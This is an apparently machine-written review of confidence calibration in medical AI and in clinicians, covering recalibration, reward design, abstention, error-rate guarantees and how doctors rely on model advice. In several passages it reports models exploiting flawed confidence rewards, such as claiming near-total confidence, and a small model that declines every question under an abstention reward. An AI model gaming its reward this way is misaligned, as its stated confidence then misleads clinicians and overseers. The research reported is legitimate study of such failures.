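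Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed the research on calibration and found that weather forecasters, who record probabilities, were quite well calibrated, while people in most other studies were overconfident. They thought the forecasters might be well calibrated because they had stated probabilities every day for years, but found little research on whether training could make other people well calibrated.

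A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow will know within a day or so whether it rained, and her forecast has no effect on the weather. But a doctor who suspects pneumonia may prescribe antibiotics, and if the patient recovers, the doctor can't be sure whether the drug cured pneumonia or a viral infection cleared up by itself.

Things other than frequent feedback may also improve calibration. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021) describes the Good Judgment Project, a group that forecast political events with exceptionally good calibration. Its members attributed this to how they had organised their teams and incentives, and presented evidence that training helped.

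### Recalibrating a model's confidence

Recalibration corrects a model's confidence figures without changing the model. Researchers collect the model's past answers, record how confident it was in each and whether it was right, and fit a formula that maps each level of stated confidence to the accuracy observed at that level. They then test the formula on answers they didn't use to fit it.

*Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) lists temperature scaling among the existing methods. This method divides the model's raw scores by a constant, T, before converting them to probabilities. Researchers choose the T that best fits past results. With two possible answers, dividing by T raises the odds to the power 1/T. If T is 2, a confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1). Temperature scaling can bring that 90% closer to 50% but never below it.

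Platt scaling adds a second constant:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

With a = 0.5 and b = −1, a confidence of 90% becomes about 52%. The constant b lets the formula lower every figure, including those already at 50%.

Isotonic regression uses no fixed formula. It assigns each confidence level the accuracy observed there, on the condition that higher stated confidence never gets a lower result. Suppose a model has answered 100 past questions at each of four levels:

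| Stated confidence | Right | Recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| 80% | 62 of 100 | 60% |
| 90% | 58 of 100 | 60% |
| 100% | 75 of 100 | 75% |

The model was right slightly less often when it said 90% than when it said 80%, so the method merges those two groups and assigns both their combined accuracy of 60%. The next time the model says 90%, the user sees 60%. This flexibility is useful when there are many past cases, but with only a few, the method will partly fit chance variation in them.

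Byun and colleagues tested these corrections on the overconfident models in their study of medical images. For the medium-sized models, Platt scaling cut the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.24 to 0.04 on fixed-choice questions and from 0.42 to 0.04 on open-ended ones. Isotonic regression did slightly better. When the researchers used bins with equal numbers of answers instead of bins of equal width, the remaining error was larger, at about 0.10. Changing the prompt helped much less. Asking for several possible answers, each with its own confidence, reduced the ECE on open-ended questions only to 0.36.

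### Why recalibration doesn't find the mistakes

Platt scaling keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't change AUROC, which depends only on that order. InternVL3-8B, one of the models Byun and colleagues tested, had an AUROC of 0.52 for its stated confidence on fixed-choice questions, both before and after Platt scaling. A well-fitted correction would give nearly all of that model's answers a confidence close to its average accuracy, without showing which were wrong. Isotonic regression can even lose information, as when it merged the 80% and 90% groups in the example.

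Improving discrimination takes new information about each answer. Byun and colleagues added a measure of whether an answer was based on the image, and lowered the model's confidence when it seemed not to be. Across all eight models, this raised AUROC by an average of 0.05, and by 0.10 for stated confidence on open-ended questions. Ren and colleagues' symptom-checking method, MedConf, works on a similar principle.

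### Training a model to state its confidence accurately

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to the ordinary reward for right answers:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

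Under this reward, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that likelihood as its confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the average reward is then p − p(1 − p), which equals p². An answer that is 80% likely to be right therefore gets an average reward of 0.64. An answer that is certainly wrong, stated with 0% confidence, avoids any penalty but gets a reward of zero.

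Some scoring rules that reward honesty are unsafe to use this way. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier score, an answer with an even chance of being right would lose about 0.19 on average, so the model would do better to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and report zero confidence in it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models also exploit flawed confidence rewards on practical datasets.

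Damani and colleagues trained a small open model on general questions that required combining facts from several texts. When trained with the ordinary reward, the model had an ECE of 0.37, an AUROC of 0.50 and an accuracy of 63%. With the new reward, it had an ECE of 0.03, an AUROC of 0.69 and nearly the same accuracy (62%). On six sets of unfamiliar questions, the new reward gave an ECE of 0.21, which was much better than the 0.46 with the ordinary reward but still far from good calibration.

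Researchers have applied similar methods to medicine. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system trained by a kind of betting game, in which a confident answer wins or loses more than a hesitant one. Two medical tests in 2026 gave mixed results.

*Just how sure are you?* trained two small models on medical images with a penalty based on the Brier score. Each model attempted every question ten times and was penalised when its stated confidence differed from the share of attempts that were right. The training also included versions of the questions with a black image or altered answer options, to teach the models to be less sure when evidence was missing. Across three sets of questions, the average ECE of one model, MedGemma, fell from 0.42 to 0.16, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.69.

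Most of the improvement in AUROC came from the set the model had trained on. On the hardest set, where 23% of its answers were right, its AUROC stayed near 0.5 and its Brier score was 0.26, worse than the 0.18 it would have scored if it had assigned 23% confidence to every answer.

In *CARE*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that their model had the lowest ECE of the seven medical models they compared, from 0.12 to 0.29 on three sets of image questions. But their reward has the same flaw as the scoring in the RadLE radiology test. A right answer earns points in proportion to the model's confidence and a wrong one loses half as many points, so a model scores best by claiming complete confidence whenever its chance of being right is above one in three.

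On each set, the model's accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) add up to between 97% and 99%, which suggests that it may have given nearly every answer about 98% confidence. Du and colleagues also found that its confidence rose during training. Much of the improvement in calibration may therefore have come from the model getting more answers right.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Training can also reward a model for declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues proposed scoring tests so that declining gets more points than a poor guess, and Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, built a similar incentive into training. They trained two small models on questions from Indian medical entrance exams, with one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and a fixed amount, r, for "I don't know". Answering then has a higher expected score than declining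 only if the chance of being right is above (1 + r) ÷ 2, which is 65% when r = 0.3.

At that setting, Qwen-3-4B answered 10.3% of questions incorrectly, down from 32.5%, and 48% correctly, down from 67.5%. It declined to answer 41%. It got 82% of the questions it answered right, but it would probably have answered nearly half of the declined questions correctly too. The test had only about 100 questions, so these figures could be off by around ten points.

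Under the same reward, the smaller Granite model declined every question. It was right less than half the time and couldn't separate its good answers from its bad ones, so declining everything scored best, since "I don't know" always earned 0.3 points and answering lost points on average. Rewarding abstention can only work as intended if the model already has some discrimination.

Giving a model the option to decline questions may achieve little on its own. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Qwen3-14B declined 22% of medical questions when the prompt allowed it to, and its accuracy fell from 48% to 37%. If declined questions were counted as wrong, declining at random would have caused about the same drop.

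### When the patients or the model change

A correction learned from past cases works only if new cases resemble them. Suppose the model in the earlier example is used at a hospital with easier cases, where it is right 85% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%. The old correction still lowers 90% to 60%, which makes the model 25 points underconfident when it would have been only five points overconfident without the correction. At a hospital with harder cases, the same correction might be too small.

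*Just how sure are you?* tested ConfTuner, another training method, for comparison. After ConfTuner training, the model Qwen2-VL had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07 on the kind of questions used in training, but 0.23 and 0.36 on two harder sets.

Updating the model can cause the same problem. On the 500 Indian exam questions, subtracting 12.5 points from GPT-4o's confidence would have removed its overconfidence. A hospital that kept subtracting them after switching to GPT-5 would have made a nearly well-calibrated model underconfident by 14 points.

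### Can a hospital guarantee an error rate?

A hospital that wants to use some of a model's answers without checking them needs to know how many of those answers will be wrong. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) studied how many answers a hospital must check locally to get a guarantee about that number, using five open models and three sets of medical image questions.

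The hospital first checks the model's answers to a sample of the hospital's own questions. For each possible confidence threshold, it then calculates how high the true error rate among the accepted answers could plausibly be. It chooses the lowest threshold at which this pessimistic estimate stays within its limit. This guarantees, with 95% certainty, that the true error rate among accepted answers is within the limit.

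Strict limits on errors require many checked answers. To guarantee at most 5% errors at a single threshold chosen in advance, the hospital would need 59 accepted answers in its sample, all correct. If it can choose among 100 thresholds, as in the study, it would need about 150, because the more thresholds it tries, the more likely it is that one will look safe by chance.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues used 1,000 checked questions about X-rays and other scans to set a single confidence threshold for five models, with a limit of 20% errors. The threshold covered only 7% of answers when confidence came from an estimator trained on ordinary photographs, but 38% when half of the checked questions were used to retrain the estimator. With 250 or fewer checked questions, no single threshold could meet the 20% limit. The best individual model had 70% of its answers covered at that limit and 27% at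 a limit of 10%. No threshold met a limit of 5%, and the researchers don't suggest that 20% errors would be acceptable in a clinic.

Skipping the pessimistic calculation is risky. When the researchers chose thresholds that had only kept the error rate below 20% in the sample, the error rate on new answers exceeded that limit in 53% of cases. With the guaranteed thresholds, it exceeded the limit in 1 of 210 cases.

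A guaranteed threshold also doesn't show that a model's confidence depends on the patient's scan. For questions about scans, a simple program that read only the question predicted which answers were right better than the best estimator trained on photographs (AUROC 0.79 compared with 0.70). It had learned which kinds of questions the models usually answered correctly. The guarantee no longer applies if the hospital changes its scanner, sees a different mix of patients or starts asking different questions. The hospital then has to check a new sample.

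### Could a doctor's confidence be recalibrated?

The same arithmetic could in principle correct a doctor's estimates. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a proposal to fit a straight line to one person's past estimates and results, and use it to adjust that person's later estimates. The difficulty is collecting enough cases. If a doctor is right 70% of the time when she says she is 90% sure, it takes about 80 of those 90% judgements to measure her accuracy to within ten points, and about 320 to measure it to within five. Covering four levels of confidence would take four times as many.

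Butler and colleagues included clinicians who had seen at least ten relevant pneumonia patients in a year. At ten a year, a doctor would need eight years to collect 80 cases, even if she reported the same confidence in each, and her skill would probably change in the meantime. Pooling different diseases would be quicker, but she might be overconfident about pneumonia and underconfident about heart failure.

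A hospital could estimate a physician's overconfidence from fewer cases if it combined her record with her colleagues' average. In the headache study, the most overconfident physician had a gap of 25 points between confidence and accuracy over 60 cases, compared with an average gap of nine. Some of that difference was probably due to chance. If physicians' true gaps typically differ from the average by about five points, a reasonable estimate of hers would be 16 to 17 points, about halfway between the two figures.

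To correct a clinician's overconfidence, someone would have to record her probability estimate for every patient and find out what happened to them, including those who never came back. She might also change her estimates once she saw her record. If she lowered them by 16 points and the hospital kept subtracting another 16, the corrected estimates would be underconfident.

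## How do clinicians respond to a model's confidence?

Correcting a model's confidence helps patients only if doctors respond to it sensibly. In experiments so far, doctors have given an accurate AI tool too little weight in some settings and followed wrong advice in others. Explanations and citations tend to make advice more persuasive whether it is right or wrong. Expert doctors are somewhat less likely to follow wrong advice, though even very experienced radiologists have done so.

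### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Some of each is unavoidable. If a model is right 95% of the time and a doctor can't tell which of its answers are wrong, always following it will lead her to follow wrong advice in one case in 20, but she would do worse if she overruled it at random.

*A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) mentions an experiment in which 67% of the physicians who had advised against treatment changed their decision when an AI suggested the opposite. Without knowing whether the AI was right, we can't tell if those physicians relied on it too much.

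*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured both errors in 46 physicians, who answered questions with and without a language model's help. Their accuracy was 82.6% with it and 70.8% without. When a physician was wrong alone and the model was right, she failed to adopt the right answer 36% of the time. When she was right alone and the model was wrong, she abandoned her answer 35% of the time, with a margin of error of about 14 points.

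### An accurate tool that doctors discounted

*AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), a study from the research institute DIW Berlin, tested 372 Danish primary care physicians. Each read six written cases of patients who might have a urinary tract infection, estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and gave a new estimate. Some physicians, chosen at random, were told that the result came from a urine dipstick, a rapid test they use routinely. Others were told that it came from an AI tool that analysed the patient's medical records. The tool was a hypothetical prediction program, not a language model.

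The researchers described the dipstick test and the AI as equally accurate, each detecting 80% of infections and correctly clearing 60% of patients without one, so the physicians had the same reason to change their estimates after either result. They changed their estimates of the chance of infection by an average of 18.5 points after a dipstick result, but by 7.6 points (41%) less after an AI result. In the AI group, 34% of physicians changed their estimates by less than three points in most of their cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group.

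With this accuracy, a positive result should double the odds of infection and a negative one should cut them to a third. The next table uses the average weights from Huang and colleagues to show the estimates of a physician who initially puts the probability of infection at 50%.

| Result | Correct new estimate | After dipstick | After AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

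The physicians mainly underweighted negative AI results. Even those who used the tool did this, although they responded to its positive results as strongly as to a positive dipstick. Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors learn in training that a negative dipstick helps rule out infection, but have no such rule for a new tool. Physicians were also 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

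Physicians who ignored the tool tended to write that they distrusted it or couldn't see how it worked. They were more likely to work in clinics that used video and email consultations less, but they didn't differ noticeably in age, gender or the quality of their prescribing.

Some discounting of the AI tool's result might be sensible, because the tool drew on the patient's history and the physicians had already read part of that history in the case description. A result that partly repeats known information should change an estimate less than a new urine test does.

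The second part of the experiment suggests that the physicians weren't reasoning this way. They saw both an AI result and a dipstick result. Half were told that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, which made the dipstick redundant, and the other half were told that it hadn't. Both groups changed their estimates by nearly the same amount. In comparable cases, physicians prescribed antibiotics almost twice as often when they saw a positive AI result and a redundant positive dipstick as when they saw only the positive AI result.

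### Wrong labels that doctors accepted

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found the opposite problem. They recruited 105 people for one experiment and 118 for another through Prolific, an online survey platform. All said they worked as doctors, but the researchers couldn't check this independently.

Each participant treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The participant decided whether to give each patient the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and didn't work at all in the second. Afterwards, participants rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group.

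| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

The labels affected both treatment and beliefs, despite the evidence from 60 patients. But that evidence was weaker than it looks, because a typical participant in the first experiment treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 "less sensitive" ones. With groups that small, chance could easily produce a difference of more than 20 percentage points between their recovery rates, so equal rates wouldn't have been strong evidence that the labels were wrong.

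Participants may also have misread the rating scale. Their ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered. Someone who took "effectiveness" to mean the share of treated patients who recovered would have answered 70 even for a useless drug. This misreading can't explain why participants rated the drug about 20 points lower for the other group, since just as many of its treated patients recovered.

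Vinas and colleagues had earlier found similar results with members of the public, using labels that weren't attributed to AI, so the AI's reputation may have added little. In the first experiment, participants' stated views of the AI's reliability had no detectable relation to how often they gave the drug. Asking doctors whether they trust a system may therefore reveal little about how much they rely on it.

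Radiologists can be misled on familiar work too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The gap between each pair of figures includes the benefit of correct suggestions as well as the harm of wrong ones, so it overstates the harm.

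The settings may explain why the Danish physicians relied on AI too little and the others too much. The Danish physicians knew the patient's symptoms, had already made their own estimate, and had read that the tool wrongly flagged 40% of healthy patients. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, only the label distinguished one patient from another. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

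### How wording, percentages and explanations convey confidence

A model can convey confidence without stating a number. "The AI recommends drug B" sounds more certain than "70% drug B, 30% drug A". An explanation can make either statement more convincing, because people often take good reasoning as a sign that the conclusion is right. However, language models can also write plausible reasons for wrong answers.

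Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested these formats on 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. The students were in their fourth to sixth years, though the paper often calls them physicians. For each of 15 prescribing questions, they divided 100% among five drugs according to how likely each was to be right, both before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The advice was right 73% of the time, compared with 62% for the students on a preliminary test. Students were paid more for giving the right drug a higher probability, under a rule that rewarded honest estimates.

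Each student saw the advice in one of four formats. The table shows the average probability that students then gave to the right drug.

| Format | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 89.0% | 10.4% |
| Percentages only | 85.7% | 18.2% |
| Recommendation and explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% |
| Percentages and explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% |

Averaged over both formats, explanations added 6.3 points when the advice was right and subtracted 4.9 when it was wrong. The net gain was about three points, because the advice was usually right.

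The harm was mainly to students who had begun with the right answer. When the AI recommended a wrong drug, these students ended up giving the right drug an average probability of 36% if the AI gave no explanation and 21% if it gave one. Explanations of wrong advice also made students surer of their answers. Khanna and colleagues measured this by how concentrated the students' probabilities were, and the change is equivalent to raising the probability of the favourite drug from about 91% to 94%.

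The results don't show that hiding the percentages would have protected students from wrong advice. Khanna and colleagues conclude that explaining wrong advice did more harm when students saw percentages (6.6 points) than when they didn't (3.1 points), but that difference is within the margin of error. After wrong advice, students who saw percentages and an explanation also gave the right drug more probability than students who saw a recommendation without percentages, whether or not it was explained.

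Showing confidence as a percentage made students more cautious about both right and wrong advice. Without explanations, the gains and losses nearly cancelled, and overall accuracy was about 68% with either format. The percentages could hardly have improved accuracy much, because they contained almost no information about which advice was wrong. When GPT-4o's confidence was above 85%, as it was in about half of the cases, it was right 74.4% of the time, only one percentage point more often than overall.

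Citations may have a similar effect to explanations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians who were wrong switched to the model's right answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. Physicians who were right switched to the model's wrong answer 8% of the time without a citation and 65% of the time with one. Without citations, then, they followed the model less often but were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Questions on which the model had a supporting source may have differed in other ways, so the citation may not account for all of the difference.

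### Are doctors harder to persuade than patients?

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared several kinds of explanation in two experiments. In the first, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. An image program made a prediction, and some participants also saw an explanation of it written by a language model. Correct predictions improved accuracy by 13.4 points when participants saw this explanation and by 8.6 points when they saw only the prediction and its confidence. Wrong predictions reduced accuracy by 21.1 points with the explanation and by 14.6 points without it.

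In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the conditions shown in other skin photographs. Their diagnoses improved whether the AI was right or wrong, and they did best when they saw the prediction and its confidence without further explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that experienced physicians resist errors in AI explanations.

When the physicians worked alone, however, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so a wrong suggestion could seldom replace a correct answer. Many of them also gave their assisted diagnosis on a second look at the photograph, and that second look could have helped them even when the AI was wrong. A task that physicians usually get right alone would better test whether they resist wrong suggestions.

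Participants in a study published in *Nature Medicine* often found vague or generic rationales more convincing, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. A vague statement such as "the border is irregular" may be partly true of many harmless moles, so it is hard to refute by looking at the photograph.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also found that lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but didn't help specialists. When the models' answers were biased, the less experienced physicians gained much less, and having the models reason step by step didn't solve the problem.

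### Model confidence in chest imaging

The most direct evidence comes from radiology. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study that Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers of varying expertise assessed 100 chest cases with a language model's advice. In one set-up, GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time. In the other, GPT-4o worked from the images themselves and was right 27% of the time.

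The odds that readers handled the advice well were 3.82 times as high when the model was more confident, and 2.06 times as high when readers had more expertise. The model's confidence mattered somewhat less to experts.

This doesn't prove that readers made good use of the model's confidence. Song and colleagues varied the model and its input, but didn't randomly assign high or low confidence to the same advice. If confident advice was more often right, readers could have done better with it simply by accepting it.

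The study also measured how often readers accepted wrong suggestions and rejected right ones. The last column of the next table illustrates the size of each odds ratio by applying it to an outcome that would otherwise have a 30% chance.

| Factor | Outcome | Odds ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better rationale | Rejecting a right suggestion | 0.79 | 25% |
| Better rationale | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 1.71 | 42% |
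| More expert reader | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 0.54 | 19% |
| More confident reader | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 0.80 | 26% |

In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a mass in her chest wall. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, but the correct diagnosis was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura (the lining around the lungs). The model's rationale described how the mass looked on the scan and scored four out of five for quality. Four of the five readers accepted the suggestion.

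In another case, the model correctly diagnosed mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection, in a man with diabetes, and its rationale scored five out of five. Three of the five readers had initially chosen other diagnoses, but all five ended with the right one. Trusting a good rationale would have led a reader to the right diagnosis here, but to a wrong one in the woman's case.

### When the doctor and the model disagree

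If a doctor and a model disagree about a diagnosis and the doctor goes with whichever is more confident, poor calibration in either can lead her to choose the answer less likely to be right. Suppose she is 90% sure, but is right only 70% of the time when she is that sure. The model gives its answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time at that level. She keeps her own answer, although the model's is more likely to be right. In another case, she is 60% sure and well calibrated, while the model gives its answer 95% confidence but is right only half the time on such patients. She switches to the model's answer, although her own is more likely to be right.

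Researchers have observed parts of the second error. In Song and colleagues' study, less confident readers accepted more wrong suggestions, and better rationales made wrong suggestions more persuasive. Khanna and colleagues found a similar pattern among students who were more accurate than average but less confident. When the advice was wrong, an explanation cut the probability they gave to the right drug from 22% to 10%. For accurate and confident students, it fell from 18% to 12.5%. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

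A model's confidence is probably most dangerous when the doctor is unsure, but neither study tested this directly. Testing it would require showing doctors the same wrong advice, stated with high or low confidence, and comparing those who were sure of their own diagnosis with those who weren't.

There is less evidence for the first error. A third of the Danish physicians ignored a useful tool, but Huang and colleagues didn't test whether those physicians were overconfident. The specialists in blood diseases may have gained nothing from the lists because they were too sure of themselves, or because they already knew the answers.

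The students' results even point the other way. When correct advice came with an explanation, students who were less accurate but more confident than average gave the right drug an average probability of 97%, compared with 90% for equally inaccurate students who were less confident. Without an explanation, the confident group did slightly worse, at 82% compared with 85%, but that difference could be due to chance. Overconfident people may change their minds when they see a good reason, or students may defer to advice that a senior doctor would reject.

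Confident doctors should change their minds less often than unsure ones, as long as their confidence is justified. To distinguish good judgement from overconfidence, researchers need to record how often doctors are right at each level of confidence, as well as how often they reject advice.

### Can doctors learn when to trust a model?

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a system to the system's reliability. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried the simplest approach, asking doctors to consider whether the AI is right. Twenty physicians at a Japanese university hospital read 20 case histories, each with an AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses. The list included the correct diagnosis in half of the cases. Ten of the physicians also had to say for each case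 whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list.

The physicians who answered this question included the correct diagnosis among their own suggestions in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the others. With so few physicians, the true effect could range from a gain of about four percentage points to a loss of about 13.

The clinicians correctly judged whether the AI's list of diagnoses contained the right one 61.5% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Most of their errors came from trusting the AI too much. They said the correct diagnosis was on the list in 87% of the cases where it was, but also in 64% of the cases where it was missing. Overall, they believed that about three-quarters of the lists contained the correct diagnosis.

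When the physicians correctly judged whether the AI's list contained the right diagnosis, their own diagnosis was right 54.5% of the time, compared with 21% when they misjudged it. This doesn't show that better judgement of the AI leads to better diagnoses, because a physician who recognises a heart attack will both diagnose it correctly and know whether it is on the list. Sakamoto and colleagues note that the physicians received no information or warning to help them notice when they trusted the system too much.

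*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of telling 272 participants how well an AI performs. Telling participants the AI's overall accuracy didn't improve their decisions, but telling them how it had performed on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. The paper's summary doesn't identify the participants as clinicians, so the results may not carry over to doctors.

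A model's overall accuracy doesn't distinguish one case from another, just as a doctor who says "70%" about every patient doesn't. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time overall, but 95% of the time on common infections and 40% on rare ones. A doctor who sees a rare infection and learns that the model got only 12 of the last 30 similar cases right has good reason to doubt its answer, even if the model reports 95% confidence. To provide this figure, a hospital needs enough similar cases with known outcomes, and it will have the fewest for rare diseases.

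Participants in that experiment made better decisions but did not report understanding the AI any better. Gurney and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn when to trust a system through experience with it more than through explanations. The result, like those of Vinas and colleagues, also suggests that researchers should measure how people use advice as well as what they say about it.

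Hospitals may also be able to reduce over-reliance by having doctors record a diagnosis before the software shows them anything. In both of Xu and colleagues' experiments, people did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its answer before making their own diagnosis. Recording a judgement first doesn't eliminate over-reliance, though. The students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment recorded their own probabilities before every piece of advice, and many still abandoned the right answer after receiving wrong advice.

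## How should a doctor's and a model's judgements be combined?

In most trials so far, doctors who could consult a language model did better than doctors who couldn't, but worse than the model alone. A fixed rule might combine the two judgements better, but only if someone has checked how often the doctor and the model are right at each level of confidence.

The simplest arrangement is for the doctor to read the model's advice and decide. She has to weigh the model's confidence against her own, so both need to be well calibrated. Alternatively, the doctor and the model can each give an opinion without seeing the other's, and a formula can combine them. The formula can correct for miscalibration if the hospital has records of past results, but it also has to allow for shared mistakes. A hospital can also divide the cases, accepting the model's answer when its confidence is above a threshold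 and passing the rest to a doctor. Calibration then matters mainly around the threshold, but the model needs good discrimination, or the cases passed to the doctor will be no harder than the others.

### Pooling two opinions

Suppose a patient has either disease A or disease B, which are equally common among such patients. The doctor is 90% sure of A and the model is 75% sure of B. If both are well calibrated and their errors are independent, Bayes' rule says to multiply their odds, which is the same as adding their log-odds. The doctor's odds are 9 to 1 in favour of A, and the model's are 3 to 1 against it:

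log-odds of A = ln 9 − ln 3 = 2.20 − 1.10 = 1.10

This corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, so the pooled opinion is A, at 75%.

Now suppose past records show that the doctor is right only 70% of the time when she says 90%, and that the model is right 90% of the time when it gives a probability of 75%. The doctor's odds for A fall to 7 to 3, and the model's odds for B rise to 9 to 1. The pooled opinion becomes B, at about 79%. These corrections assume that the doctor is overconfident and the model underconfident. If both were already well calibrated, a hospital that applied the corrections would switch to the less likely diagnosis.

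When the diseases aren't equally common, the formula has to count the starting probability only once. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and the doctor and the model each put one patient's chance at 50%. Each has found evidence that raises the odds ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they raise the odds 81-fold, to 9:1, or 90%. Adding the two log-odds would give 50%.

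### When both make the same mistakes

A doctor and a model usually read the same notes, and the model learned medicine from what doctors wrote, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The next table shows 100 cases like the corrected example, in which the doctor is right 70 times and the model 90 times. In the last column, they are both wrong in seven cases, instead of the three expected if their errors were independent.

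| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63 | 67 |
| Only the doctor right | 7 | 3 |
| Only the model right | 27 | 23 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 7 |
| Model right when they disagree | 79% | 88% |
| Both right when they agree | 95% | 91% |

When a doctor and a model tend to make the same errors, their agreement is less reassuring, and there is more reason to follow the more accurate of the two when they disagree. If the doctor made all ten of the model's errors too, she would never be right when the model was wrong, so the combined judgement should be the model's whenever they disagreed.

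A simulation in Spain suggests that doctors and AI often make the same errors on difficult cases. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, ran an AI assistant in the background while family doctors questioned simulated patients. Even when the doctors couldn't see the assistant's suggestions, their first diagnosis matched its leading suggestion in 38.8% of the consultations where that suggestion was wrong.

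Ignoring shared errors can invalidate a safety guarantee. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had five models answer the same questions about medical images. When they treated the five answers to each question as independent evidence, it seemed they could accept 27% of answers and keep the error rate below 20%, but the error rate on new questions was 20.9%. The correct calculation allowed them to accept only 6% of answers.

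Averaging a doctor's and a model's probabilities is more cautious than adding their log-odds. If they each give a diagnosis an 80% probability, the average is 80%, while adding log-odds gives 94%. The average is closer to the truth when both rely on the same evidence.

*Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* tested a weighted average. Clinicians and an image program judged 100 cases in which the fetus either had a normal corpus callosum (the nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain) or lacked one. The program's probability counted for 70% of the final score when the clinician was junior and 50% when the clinician was senior. With the original confidence figures for diseases A and B, the pooled score for A would be 57.5% for a senior clinician and 44.5% for a junior one, so the diagnosis would depend on the weights.

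Senior clinicians were right 96.8% of the time alone and 98.1% with the program, which was right about 97% of the time alone. These differences amount to about one fetus in 100 cases. Weighting each clinician's judgement by their past results would probably work better than weighting it by seniority, since experience doesn't reliably improve calibration.

### Mixed groups of physicians and models

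When diagnoses are open-ended, two judges who are both wrong can name different diseases, so their errors are easier to outvote. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used this fact in the largest test of pooling so far. They took 2,133 written cases and 40,762 sets of physicians' diagnoses from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform, and had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each list the five most likely diagnoses for every case.

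Software first matched different names for the same disease. Each source had a weight based on its accuracy on other cases. A diagnosis scored that weight divided by its rank on the source's list, and its scores were added across lists. Suppose a physician with a weight of 0.4 lists pneumonia and then heart failure, and a model with a weight of 0.5 lists pulmonary embolism and then pneumonia. Pneumonia scores 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65, pulmonary embolism 0.5 and heart failure 0.2. Pneumonia ranks first, although the model has more weight and ranked it second.

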